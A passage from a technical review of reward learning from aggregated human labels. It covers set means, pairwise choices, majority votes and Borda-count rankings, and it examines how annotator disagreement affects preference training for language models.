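Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues use a simple case to prove that no method can do better in general. Suppose half of all responses contain a worked example, and the developer wants to know whether annotators like worked examples. Either 60% of responses with one and 40% of those without get a good label, or the reverse. In both cases, half of all labels are good.

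A single label has a 60% chance of being good under one hypothesis and a 40% chance under the other. The label's standard deviation is 0.49, so the difference of 0.2 is about 0.41 standard deviations. Now take a random set of 100 responses, of which 55 contain a worked example and 45 do not, a typical imbalance. The expected number of good labels is 51 under one hypothesis and 49 under the other, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The difference is again about 0.41 standard deviations, so the set of 100 is no more informative than the single label.

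In the general argument, β is the average squared difference between the two hypotheses' predictions, which is 0.04 here. For large sets, one published share provides at most about β bits of information about which hypothesis is true. Choosing reliably between two hypotheses requires a fixed fraction of a bit, so a developer needs on the order of 1/β sets and K/β examples.

The hypotheses are hard to tell apart only if they agree on the overall share of good labels. If they differ on it by Δ, on the order of 1/Δ² examples are enough, whatever the set size, because the developer can count all the good labels. Aggregation makes differences between responses harder to learn, but not the overall share.

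### What one set mean is worth

Fisher information lets us state this exactly for ratings. Suppose the reward is r(X) = a + η · φ(X), where a is the common level, η is a list of unknown weights and φ is a list of known features with mean zero and covariance matrix C. One individual rating with noise variance σ² provides information 1/σ² about a and, on average, C/σ² about η.

A set mean has noise variance σ²/K, so it carries K/σ² about the level, as much as K separate ratings. What it reveals about η also depends on how much the average features vary from set to set. For K independent responses, the covariance of the average features is C/K, and the information about η is

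(C/K) · (K/σ²) = C/σ²

Averaging K ratings divides the noise variance by K, but it also divides the variation between sets by K. A set mean therefore gives as much information as K individual ratings about the overall reward level, but only as much as one rating about the reward model's weights.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 ratings with a noise standard deviation of 1. Half of the responses contain a worked example, and the developer wants to estimate how much this adds to the reward. With individual ratings, the standard error of the estimate is 0.0063. With 25,000 means of four ratings each, it is 0.0126, as if the developer had discarded three quarters of the ratings. The developer would need 400,000 ratings in sets of four to get back to 0.0063. The standard error of the common level is 0.0032 whether the original 100,000 ratings are individual or averaged in fours.

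Estimates are even less precise when the responses in a set share a prompt, because the set mean then mostly reflects the prompt's own level, which the policy does not need. If the reward model can give each prompt any level, a prompt's first set mean only determines that level. The table shows the standard error for the worked example when the developer divides the same 100,000 ratings among different numbers of prompts.

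| Sets of four per prompt | Prompts | Standard error from set means | Standard error from individual ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | No estimate possible | 0.0073 |
| 2 | 12,500 | 0.0179 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.0141 | 0.0065 |

Individual ratings lose little because the prompt's level cancels when the developer compares two responses. Collecting one set for each of many prompts is the worst choice here, even though it seems to give the most varied data.

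A real reward model is less flexible than this, since it predicts a new prompt's level from its text. Suppose the errors in its predicted levels have a standard deviation of 0.5. Their variance, 0.25, equals the noise variance in a mean of four ratings. With one set per prompt, the 25,000 means are then as informative as 12,500 ratings for learning differences. An annotator whose mood shifts all four ratings together has the same effect.

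Pairwise choices avoid this problem. If annotators make the same Gaussian errors when choosing as when rating, a choice between two nearly equal responses is worth 2/π (about 0.64) of an individual rating for learning differences, or 0.32 per response read. A mean of four is worth 0.25 per response if the developer knows the prompt's level exactly, and about 0.13 with the prediction errors above. For policy training, developers who can choose the format should therefore prefer pairwise choices to means of four, even though each choice yields only one bit.

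### Building better sets

So far the sets have been random. If a feature has correlation ρ between any two responses in a set of K, the set mean gives as much information about that feature's weight as 1 + (K − 1)ρ individual ratings. For sets of four, this is 2.5 ratings at a correlation of 0.5 and four at a correlation of 1. A developer who can choose which responses to average should therefore group similar ones.

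Chen and colleagues use the extreme version of this for their additive models, grouping items that have exactly the same value of a feature, such as length. They repeat the grouping for each feature, so every item belongs to several sets. The lossless training described earlier for squared error then also works for cross-entropy and several other losses.

The method does not work for an ordinary reward model, because the model's parameters all interact. Estimating a term for the combination of length and tone would require sets that match on both, and a language model uses far more combinations of features than anyone could publish means for.

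PriorBoost, the algorithm of Javanmard, Fahrbach and Mirrokni, instead groups responses by predicted reward. They show that, for the instance-level loss, the bias has an upper limit proportional to how much the expected ratings vary within sets. The sets that minimise this variation are consecutive blocks in a list sorted by expected rating. Nobody knows the expected ratings at the start, so the algorithm learns them in rounds:

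1. Split the unlabelled responses into T parts.
2. Form random sets from the first part, obtain their means and train a model with the instance-level loss.
3. Use the model to predict ratings for the next part, sort the responses by prediction and cut the list into blocks of at least K.
4. Obtain the means of these blocks, train a new model on them alone and return to step 3 until no parts are left.

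The shrinkage in the first round does no harm, because sorting uses only the order of the predictions. Each new model is trained without the earlier data, since the means of poorly sorted sets would pull its predictions back towards the average.

In their linear model, the error falls to zero as data accumulate if the responses are sorted correctly. With random sets, it stays above roughly (1 − 1/K)² times the squared length of the true weight vector. This floor comes from the same shrinkage, so a developer who rescales the rewards would benefit less from sorting than the theorem implies. Sorting still adds information because it widens the gap between set means. Suppose a prompt has eight responses with rewards from 1 to 8. Sorted sets of four have expected means of 2.5 and 6.5, a gap of 4, while the gap between two random sets is typically about 1.7.

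Sorting helps only with qualities that the sorting score reflects. If the first model's scores don't reflect annotators' dislike of flattery, flattering responses remain scattered among the sets, and each mean still gives only about as much information about flattery as one rating. Sorting is also incompatible with debiasing, which assumes that the other responses in each set are chosen at random. In a set whose members all have a reward of 4, with a population mean of 2.5 and K = 4, the debiased label would be 8.5 instead of 4.

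All of this requires the developer to choose the sets before anyone computes the means, which is impossible with a dataset that is already public. It also works against one reason for publishing only means, which is to withhold individual ratings, because the mean of four nearly equal ratings is close to each of them.

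## How well has learning from set summaries worked in experiments?

Models trained on the means of small sets have predicted individual values nearly as well as models trained on individual labels, but those experiments used tables of numbers, overlapping sets and exact averages. Results for text are weaker. In the experiment closest to preference training, people's preferences between whole answers gave very little information about which sentences were at fault.

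### Means and ranks of tabular data

Zhang and colleagues first tested their framework on six public datasets where the task is to predict a number from a few measurements, such as a power plant's output from the weather. They hid the individual labels and gave the model only either the mean label of each random set of four items or which of two items had the higher label. The table shows errors on individual test items for boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees.

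| Dataset | Individual labels | Means, set-level loss | Means, instance-level loss | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abalone | 4.74 | 4.80 | 7.89 | 5.04 |
| airfoil | 3.84 | 4.63 | 28.65 | 6.18 |
| auto-mpg | 7.91 | 9.53 | 36.31 | 9.97 |
| concrete | 24.80 | 31.84 | 172.35 | 38.11 |
| housing | 13.12 | 14.85 | 52.23 | 23.49 |
| power-plant | 11.84 | 12.82 | 170.10 | 26.06 |

With the set-level loss, squared error was between 1% and 28% higher than with individual labels. The increase was probably this small because the experiment used as many sets as there were data points, so each training item appeared in four or more sets on average. For learning differences between items, a set mean is worth about one individual label, so the means together were worth about as much as the individual labels. Sets that did not overlap would have supplied only a quarter as many means. An organisation that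 already holds the scores can publish averages for overlapping sets without collecting more grades, but when annotators grade whole batches, every extra mean requires another grade.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the set size from 2 to 16. For boosted trees on the airfoil dataset, the error hardly changed (4.87 to 4.98), but for linear models it rose from 23.08 to 30.91. The linear models were probably undertrained. Averaging 16 items makes the loss 16 times flatter in the directions that separate one item from another, so gradient descent needs more steps, and each linear model was trained for only 20 passes through the data.

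Ranks leave an additive constant undetermined, so for the ranks column Zhang and colleagues chose the most favourable constant C before computing the error:

min over C of (1/N) Σ (Z_i − (Ẑ_i + C))² = Var(Z − Ẑ)

where Ẑ is the prediction. The result is the variance of the errors. For preference data, the equivalent would be to remove a separate constant for each prompt. By this measure, ranks did 6% to 120% worse than individual labels, even with ten times as many comparisons as data points.

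Squared error also makes the instance-level loss look worse than it is for anyone who only needs the order. The power plant's output has a variance of about 291, of which trees trained on individual labels leave 11.84 unexplained. Suppose a model learned the predictable part equally well but shrank it by a factor of four, as the theory says the instance-level loss does. It would miss three quarters of every deviation from the average, and its squared error would be

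(3/4)² × (291 − 11.84) + 11.84 ≈ 169

The measured error was 170.10. The same calculation for airfoil gives 28.5, against a measured 28.65. Shrinkage therefore accounts for almost all of the baseline's error, and shrinkage alone leaves every item in the right order. The baseline's ordering may still have been somewhat worse than with the set-level loss, because undoing the shrinkage would also multiply the squared estimation error by 16. Zhang and colleagues did not report a rescaled baseline or a rank correlation, which would have shown whether it was.

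Training on ranks failed badly on some of the 20 further datasets that Zhang and colleagues tested. On one housing dataset, house-16h, a linear model trained on ranks had an error variance of 1,462,200, compared with 22.33 for individual labels and 21.28 for means. They suspect that heavy-tailed labels were the cause. With Gaussian noise, the penalty for an upset grows with the square of the predicted gap, so a few extreme items can distort training. The penalty in the Bradley-Terry loss grows only in proportion to the gap, and a linear model trained with that loss reached 22.69 on the same data. The two noise models predict nearly the same probabilities, but their effects on training can differ greatly when the predictions are far off.

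(The Bradley-Terry loss did worse elsewhere, with an error variance of 294.07 for boosted trees on power-plant, about the same as predicting a constant. It fixes the noise scale at 1 whatever the units of the labels, and this score penalises a wrong scale even when the order is right.)

### Larger sets without overlap

Applebaum and colleagues tested yes-or-no labels in sets of up to 2,048 items. Their sets did not overlap, so doubling the set size halved the number of published shares. The tasks included telling odd from even handwritten digits, recognising cats in small photographs and classifying particle collisions. The researchers compared the standard set-level loss, the debiased loss from 2023 and their own lower-variance version. They scored each model on individual test items by log loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct label.

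The standard set-level loss did best on smaller sets. As sets grew, the new method overtook it on every task except the digits, which are easy to classify. This fits the known tendency of the set-level loss to do worse as sets grow when the model cannot represent the truth. At 2,048 items per set, no method learned anything useful from these datasets, which is unsurprising for the digits because 60,000 training images make only 29 sets of that size.

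A stream of advertising data gave a better test of very large sets. The model predicted clicks in each block of 65,536 advertisements before training on that block's summaries. Even with sets of 2,048, the new method performed better than the others throughout the stream.

Applebaum and colleagues used the same log loss they reported to choose the learning rate and, for the fixed datasets, when to stop training, so the figures are somewhat optimistic for all three methods. Log loss also improves when a model predicts the overall share of yeses correctly, which policy training does not need. Since annotators are unlikely to grade hundreds of responses at once, the most relevant finding for preference data is that the simple set-level loss works best when sets are small.

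### One reward for a stretch of actions

A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning when an agent takes many actions and then receives one reward for all of them. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, studied this with simulated robots learning to run, hop or balance. In their main experiments, the agent received only the sum of its rewards over 5 to 500 steps, or over a whole episode of up to 1,000. They trained a transformer to predict a reward for each step, with the predictions adding up to the observed sum, and then used these predicted rewards to train the agent. The transformer uses the steps before and after the one it is scoring, and it also learns to predict the robot's next state.

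One baseline divides each sum equally among the steps in its stretch, much as the instance-level loss assigns a set's mean to every response in it. Another trains the agent on the sums directly. The table shows average total rewards when stretches varied in length and could overlap or leave gaps. Each cell gives the results for two such arrangements.

| Robot | Sums used directly | Equal shares | Learned shares |
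|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1; −3 | 369; 369 | 5,123; 5,168 |
| Hopper | 318; 329 | 3,353; 3,296 | 3,500; 3,500 |
| Walker | 193; 176 | 4,145; 4,179 | 4,983; 5,202 |

Learned shares helped greatly with the four-legged Ant but only slightly with the Hopper. With short stretches of fixed length, agents trained on learned shares performed almost as well as agents that saw the reward for every step. When Tang and colleagues replaced the sum with other summaries, such as one dominated by the largest rewards in the stretch, methods that relied on the sum performed much worse.

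These successes don't transfer directly to preference training, because an agent can learn well without knowing the reward for each step. Tang and colleagues prove that if the predicted rewards add up to the observed reward in every stretch of steps, the best policies are the same as under the original rewards. Suppose two steps in a stretch earn 1 and 5, and the model predicts 3 for each. The total is still 6, so the error doesn't change which episodes are best. But if two responses to a prompt have rewards of 1 and 5 and the reward model gives each a 3, training won't favour the better one. The robot experiments also used rewards from a fixed formula, without human error, and the agent kept collecting new data as its behaviour changed.

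### Sentence scores from labels for whole texts

*FRACTAL* (Makhija, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) treats a text as a set of sentences and tries to recover a score for each sentence from one label for the whole text. This requires an assumption about how sentence scores combine, and the paper chooses one for each task. A maths solution is correct only if every step is, so its label is the minimum of the step labels. A passage contains the answer to a question if any sentence does, so its label is the maximum of the sentence labels. For preferences between two answers, the paper assumes that people compare the answers' mean sentence scores.

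FRACTAL supplements the set-level loss with a prior guess about each sentence, usually based on how similar it is to the question or source text. It also retrains the model on the most probable sentence labels that agree with the label for the whole text. If a summary is faithful to its sources, for example, every sentence gets a good label. If it is unfaithful but the model considers every sentence good, the least convincing sentence gets a bad label. The retraining step was not available for preferences.

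The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen positive sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Dataset and label | Assumed summary | Sentence labels | Set-level loss | FRACTAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-Feedback: preferred answer | Mean | 0.652 | 0.511 | 0.537 |
| MultiSpanQA: passage contains answer | Maximum | 0.734 | 0.662 | 0.687 |
| WikiCatSum: faithful summary | Minimum | 0.831 | 0.478 | 0.643 |
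| AquaMuSe: faithful summary | Minimum | 0.878 | 0.747 | 0.815 |
| PRM800K: correct maths solution | Minimum | 0.652 | 0.562 | 0.593 |

On a sixth dataset, FiRA, whose relevance ratings run from 0 to 4, FRACTAL had an average error of 0.293, compared with 0.283 for a model trained on sentence labels.

Makhija and colleagues report that FRACTAL achieves up to 93% of fully supervised performance with about 10% of the labels. This percentage is a ratio of two scores, and guessing alone would score 0.5. If 0.5 is subtracted from both scores, FRACTAL keeps about 80% of the supervised model's advantage over guessing on MultiSpanQA and 83% on AquaMuSe, but 61% on PRM800K, 43% on WikiCatSum and only 24% on QA-Feedback.

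QA-Feedback is the most relevant of these datasets because its labels are human preferences between sets. Measuring each sentence's similarity to the source passage, without any preferences, scored 0.535. Adding the 14,000 preferences to this prior barely improved the score. A supervised model trained on about 19,000 sentence labels reached 0.576. One likely reason the preferences helped so little is that the test covered only irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, whereas people may also prefer an answer because it is more accurate or complete. Each preference then reflects several qualities at once, and no number of such labels would isolate those being tested.

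Labels based on a maximum or minimum can be more informative. If a passage does not contain the answer, none of its sentences does, so one negative passage label also labels every sentence in it. On MultiSpanQA, FRACTAL scored 0.687 with about 5,000 passage labels, while a supervised model with 9,400 sentence labels scored 0.658, though the difference is within the spread between runs.

Makhija and colleagues then used the sentence scores as rewards for training language models. On PRM800K, the share of correct final answers rose from 18.9% with rewards for whole solutions to 24.2% with rewards for steps. The results on QA-Feedback conflict. ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, rose from 42.8 to 43.2. But in the published table, Claude 3 Opus judged the answers from the model trained on preferences alone more relevant for 62.7% of the questions, and those from the FRACTAL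 model more relevant for 37.3%. The paper does not discuss these figures, which contradict its conclusion unless the two entries were swapped.

The maths result is good evidence that splitting one label among the parts of a response can improve training, but it does not show that a mean over several responses can be split in the same way. A step in a solution is often objectively right or wrong, and a single error makes the whole solution wrong. There is no comparable rule for how a person's opinions of four separate essays combine into one grade.

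### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained a language-model reward model on set means or set rankings alone. Multi-sample preference optimisation comes close for rankings, but it trained the language model directly.

The simplest test would take individual human ratings, hide them and train on their averages. HelpSteer2 is not ideal for this because it has only two responses per prompt, too few to form different sets. Sets could mix prompts, but a more useful dataset would have 16 responses per prompt, all from one language model and each with its own rating. The experiment could then proceed as follows:

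1. Divide each prompt's responses at random into four sets of four and compute the means.
2. Train copies of one reward model on the individual ratings, on pairwise choices, on the set means with each of the available losses, and on comparisons between sets.
3. Test every copy on new prompts, using individual choices between two responses and the error variance after removing one constant per prompt.
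4. Train a language model with each reward model, tuning τ separately, and have people compare the results.

According to the theory, a reward model trained on means with the set-level loss should need about four times as many ratings as one trained on individual ratings if it can predict each prompt's overall level from the text, and about five times as many if it has to learn that level from the four means. A much larger gap would suggest that the network was matching the training means without learning to tell the responses apart.

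Two variations would test the assumptions behind the method. In one, each set would contain one response from each of four language models. The reward model should then fit the means well but be unable to rank the four models reliably. In the other, annotators would give a single grade to a set of four responses. Comparing those grades with the averages of separate ratings would show whether people average the responses or let one bad response lower the grade for the whole set.

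## What do vote shares, majority labels and consensus rankings reveal when annotators disagree?

In a panel vote, several annotators judge the same pair of responses, and the developer sees only the vote share, the majority's choice or a merged ranking. If the annotators share one reward function and differ only by noise, the developer can infer how much better one response is even from majority labels, as long as they know how many people voted. If the annotators want different things, votes show how often people choose a response but not how much they value it on average.

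### Panels that share one reward

Suppose every annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same rewards. As the panel grows, the share of votes for y1 converges to a single annotator's probability p of choosing it, and the reward gap follows directly:

r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) = log(p / (1 − p))

A vote share of 70% means a gap of 0.85, and 90% means a gap of 2.20. Publishing the vote count instead of the individual votes loses no information here, because who cast which vote doesn't matter.

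A majority label loses more. For a panel of n people, with n odd, the probability that the majority prefers y1 is

Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. With five voters, a 70% preference becomes an 84% majority. If the developer fits the Bradley-Terry model as though one person had supplied the label, the inferred gap is 1.64 instead of 0.85. The last column below shows how much of the Fisher information in five separate votes the majority label keeps.

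| One annotator's choice | True gap | Majority of five | Inferred gap | Inflation | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 59% | 0.38 | 1.88 times | 69% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 84% | 1.64 | 1.93 times | 54% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 99.1% | 4.75 | 2.16 times | 13% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99.999% | 11.53 | 2.51 times | 0.2% |

The developer can raise τ to offset the inflation, but no single value corrects every pair, because large gaps grow more than small ones.

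The remedy is to use the majority probability in the likelihood. For a label that favours y_w over y_l, the corrected loss is

−log Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))))

and the same range of k as before. With n = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The majority probability rises strictly with p, so the earlier proof for pairwise choices still applies and the reward differences are identifiable. However, the developer needs the panel size for every label. An 84% majority could come from panels of five whose members each choose the better response 70% of the time, or from single annotators who choose it 84% of the time.

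Panels of even size need a rule for ties. If a coin flip breaks them, a panel of four gives exactly the same majority probability as a panel of three, so the fourth vote adds no information to the majority label.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) works out the large-sample theory for yes-or-no labels and a model that weights known features. Pairwise choices fit this setup if the features are differences between two responses. When the features are normally distributed, ordinary logistic regression on majority labels inflates the weights in proportion to √n. The relative sizes of the weights are still right in the limit, but their variance falls only as 1/√n, compared with 1/n when the developer uses every vote.

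Majority labels have an advantage when the assumed noise model is wrong. Cheng and colleagues show that extra votes per item then stop improving the rate for the method that uses all of them, while the majority method keeps its 1/√n rate. But in their experiments on two real datasets and a partly simulated one, training on all the labels gave better calibrated probabilities and fewer classification errors than training on majority labels.

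### When annotators want different things

Now let each annotator u have a separate reward function r_u. The vote share for y1 converges to the average of people's choice probabilities:

E_u[logistic(r_u(x, y1) − r_u(x, y2))]

A developer who wants the average reward needs the average gap E_u[r_u(x, y1) − r_u(x, y2)], but the logistic function of that gap generally differs from the vote share. The logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends, so a person with a gap of 10 adds barely more to the vote share than a person with a gap of 4.

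Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example in which 90% of people slightly prefer y2, by 0.5, and the other 10% find it offensive and prefer y1 by 10.5. The vote share for y2 is

0.9 × 62% + 0.1 × 0% = 56%

so ordinary training concludes that y2 is better by 0.24. On average, y1 is better by 0.6.

The way panels split cannot reveal such a minority if each panel is a fresh random sample and everyone votes once. Each vote then independently has a 56% chance of going to y2, and panels would split in exactly the same way if everybody shared a reward gap of 0.24. Shirali and colleagues prove a related result that no method which minimises a sum of losses over separate anonymous comparisons can consistently estimate how much the reward gap varies between people. Distinguishing differences in taste from noise takes other evidence,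 such as several choices by the same person.

### The voting rule inside Bradley-Terry training

With only two responses, a fitted reward model can reproduce the vote share exactly. With three or more, a mixture of people with different rewards usually produces vote shares that no single reward function fits, so the fitted model can only approximate them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that if all pairs are equally common in the data, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda count, the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. The name comes from an election rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

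The proof takes one step. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, the derivative with respect to each response's reward is zero, which means that

average over y′ of logistic(r(y) − r(y′)) = average over y′ of P(y beats y′)

The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

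Shirali and colleagues restate the result for DPO and let the alternatives come from any distribution, namely whichever one supplied the responses in the dataset. The ranking therefore depends on how the developer sampled responses, even with unlimited data. In their example, two equally common types of people judge three responses. (The Borda counts below include draws of the response itself, which count as half a win.)

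| Response | Type A's reward | Type B's reward | Average reward | Borda count if 2% of samples are y3 | Borda count if a third are y3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 50.0% | 52.4% |
| y2 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 50.1% | 50.7% |
| y3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 45.3% | 46.8% |

Neither type ranks y3 first, but its frequency determines which of the other two ranks higher. Their order flips when y3's share rises from 2% to 4%.

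Siththaranjan and colleagues find that Borda count and average reward rank responses in the same way if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. Otherwise, the rankings can differ. If annotators judge without noise, a response's Borda count is the percentage of all responses that each person likes less, averaged over people. That percentage cannot exceed 100 however much somebody cares. In the paper's hypothetical example, an assistant for college applicants learns from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Leaving it out wins the vote, even though this saves the majority only a little time and greatly harms some poorer students.

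Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, treating party affiliation as a person's type and estimating each party's rewards from how often its members chose each answer. In 306 questions, or 20%, some change in the sampling distribution would alter the Borda ranking, and in 136 it would change the top answer. Among the questions where the ranking could change, half required moving less than 23% of the probability from some answers to others (a total variation distance below 0.23). These figures come from a search for the smallest change that works, so they do not measure how often an ordinary difference in data collection would alter a ranking. Shirali and colleagues also report that Borda count and average reward agreed on most questions, possibly because the parties often answered alike.

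One exception was a question about buying an electric car. Borda count put "not too likely" first, although every group ranked it second or third. The average reward was highest for "not at all likely", the Republicans' first choice.

### Majority labels and consensus rankings as voting rules

Merging votes before training changes the voting rule again. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone votes according to their ranking. The table shows each response's average probability of beating the other two when a randomly drawn panel labels each pair, for several panel sizes.

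| Label on each pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator's choice | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Majority of three | 65% | 68% | 18% |
| Majority of five | 68% | 66% | 16% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Response A is the favourite of 60% of people and the last choice of everyone else, while B is nobody's last choice. A reward model trained on individual choices or on majority votes from panels of three ranks B first, but one trained on majority votes from panels of five ranks A first. A developer who enlarges the panels to get cleaner labels therefore also changes whose preferences prevail.

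OpenAssistant's published ranks come from a similar procedure. As Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues explain in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, the project merged its volunteers' rankings by Tideman's method, which has three steps:

1. For each pair of replies, count how many volunteers preferred each one.
2. List the winning results from strongest to weakest.
3. Go down the list and accept each result unless it contradicts those already accepted.

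In their example, two volunteers rank the replies A, B, C and one ranks them B, A, C. A and B each beat C by three votes to none, and A beats B by two to one, so the consensus is A, B, C. Anyone who downloads only that order cannot tell that the volunteers disagreed about first place but all ranked C last.

If the majorities do not form a cycle, the consensus agrees with the majority on every pair. A developer who treats it as one person's ranking will then inflate the reward gaps, just as with majority labels. As the panel grows, the order varies less from one panel to the next. In the limit, it shows only which response in each pair has majority support, not the size of the reward gap. But if three volunteers submit the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, the majorities form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A tie-breaking rule must then choose an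 order, and the published order looks the same as a real consensus.

Choosing a single winner can also hide widespread approval of the other responses. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three Malaysian participants per prompt to mark each of three responses as acceptable or not. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses had majority approval, so a label naming one winner would have dropped a response that most of the panel accepted. Responses shown in position C won on only 14 prompts but had majority approval on 73. The study had only 20 participants, and someone who accepts two responses may still clearly prefer one.

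### Can any method recover the average reward?

The Borda result covers one training method, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can extract the average reward from the votes of annotators without noise, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. Proposition 5.1 of Shirali and colleagues extends the impossibility to any choice model in which probabilities vary continuously with rewards, including Bradley-Terry. As long as there are at least two responses and two types of people, no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons.

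Their simplest proof takes any population, multiplies everybody's rewards by a large number γ, and adds people who are indifferent between all responses until the original people make up only 1/γ of the total. The average rewards stay the same, but nearly all the votes become coin flips. If A was better than B by 1 on average and γ is 100, then 1% of people prefer A by about 100 and the rest are indifferent, so A gets 50.5% of the votes. If γ is 10,000, A gets 50.005%. For any fixed number of votes, a large enough γ makes the data practically indistinguishable from coin flips. The same is true of a population whose average favours B, so no method can do better than guessing which response has the higher average reward.

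This proof requires rewards of unlimited size, but the problem remains when rewards are limited. In the offensive-response example, all rewards lie between −10 and 1, and the vote still favours the wrong response.

A different kind of panel makes the average identifiable. Suppose the developer knows that the population consists of K equally common types and obtains one vote from each type on every pair. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds that type u prefers y1 are e^Δu, where Δu is that type's reward gap. The votes are independent, so the odds multiply:

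P(all prefer y1) / P(all prefer y2) = e^(Δ1 + … + ΔK)

The exponent is K times the average gap. With three types whose gaps are 2, 1 and −1.5, the panel is unanimous for y1 11.7% of the time and for y2 2.6% of the time. The ratio is 4.5, or e^1.5, which correctly implies an average gap of 0.5. Shirali and colleagues turn this into a loss for DPO. For each unanimous panel it is

−log logistic(K · h)

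where h is the DPO reward of the panel's choice minus that of the other response. All other panels are ignored. They prove that minimising this loss gives a consistent estimate of the policy that is optimal for the average reward.

This works because each type has one voter. Unanimous panels of random strangers would not help, because their votes are independent draws with the same probability. In the example of the offensive response, three strangers agree on y2 about twice as often as they agree on y1, and minimizing the loss would again rate y2 as better by 0.24. Keeping only the examples on which randomly chosen annotators agree therefore does not correct a biased vote.

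Requiring unanimity can discard nearly all the data, especially on the most divisive pairs. If two of four types choose y1 95% of the time and the other two choose y2 95% of the time, only about one panel in 220 is unanimous.

Theorem 6.2 covers losses that depend on the prompt and the responses only through the probabilities that π and π_ref assign. If there are at least four equally common types and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, any such loss that leads to the optimal policy must ignore every panel that disagrees. This is because the slope of the expected loss has to be zero at the true average gap, whatever combination of individual gaps produced that average. With at least four types, there are so many combinations that the slope must be zero separately for every split vote. Other methods can still learn from split votes. For example, a developer could train one reward model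 per type on all the votes and average their outputs, but this requires training and storing several models.

Shirali and colleagues tested the loss by training Llama-3-8B on the Anthropic-HH pairs. They simulated the preferences of three types of annotator, who wanted long, short or medium-length texts. In the baseline, one randomly chosen type labelled each pair. The table shows how often the trained model agreed with the average reward on test pairs, averaged over five runs.

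| Trained model | One random type per pair | Unanimous panels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Policy (DPO) | 67.4% | 71.7% |

Unanimous panels did better in all five runs, though the gain for policies ranged from 1 to almost 9 percentage points. The experiment lost no data because the simulated annotators voted on each pair repeatedly until they agreed. People cannot do that without remembering their earlier answers. Unanimous labels are also less noisy than single votes, so some of the improvement may come from the reduced noise and be unrelated to differences in taste.

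### Is the average reward the right target?

So far we have used the average reward as the standard, though not everyone accepts it. Shirali and colleagues argue for it because choices never reveal the overall level of anyone's rewards. Adding 5 to all of Ana's rewards changes none of her choices, so they argue that it should not change the population's ranking of responses. They prove that, under mild conditions, any formula that combines people's rewards for a response and meets this requirement must be a weighted sum plus a constant. Giving everyone the same weight yields the average. Maximising the reward of the worst-off person violates the requirement, because adding 5 to Ana's rewards can change who is worst off. The theorem does not cover Borda count, which scores a response by comparing it with others.

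The argument fixes the level of each person's rewards but not their scale. Bradley-Terry measures rewards relative to the noise in each person's choices, so an annotator who chooses consistently appears to have stronger preferences than a careless one who cares just as much. Averaging those rewards gives the consistent annotator more influence. Voting limits this effect because each person can contribute at most one vote to a comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues raise a related objection to their own example, that a system that caters to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

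Another practical advantage of Borda count is that anonymous votes are enough to determine it. Its result depends on the sampling distribution, but a developer with vote shares for every relevant pair can openly fix a distribution of alternatives in advance and reweight the data to match it. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, list two further properties in its favour. If some people move a response up in their rankings, its chance of being the output cannot fall, and a response that everyone prefers to another will rank above it.

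Even someone who cares only about the average may have to settle for a voting rule, in which case the question is how much it loses. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by *distortion*, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. They limit every person's utility to between 0 and 1 and multiply it by a number β in the Bradley-Terry formula. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

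(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Even annotators with the strongest possible preference choose the option they prefer only 73% of the time when β is 1, compared with 99.3% when β is 5. The unavoidable distortion rises from 1.08 to 2.5.

The proof uses a small minority with strong preferences. Suppose β = 5, and 1% of people get a utility of 1 from response a and nothing from any other, while the remaining 99% get about 0.004 from every response except a. Every vote then splits 50–50. Response a has 2.5 times the average utility of the others, but it can't be identified from the votes. Supporters of the average reward can call this a serious loss, while supporters of voting can reasonably doubt that the 1% should decide what everyone receives.

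Choosing the Borda winner has a distortion of at most the square of that formula, or about 6.4 for β = 5. This bound no longer holds when a KL limit keeps the policy close to π_ref. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which nearly all comparisons involve a popular response c that the policy is hardly allowed to produce. Of the two remaining responses, a is mildly liked by most people and b is loved by a tiny minority. Both nearly always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often and so gets the higher reward. In a direct vote, a would beat b about 73% of the time. In such cases the distortion grows exponentially with β. The example requires the dataset's responses to differ greatly from the reference policy's. How large the distortion can get when they match is an open question.

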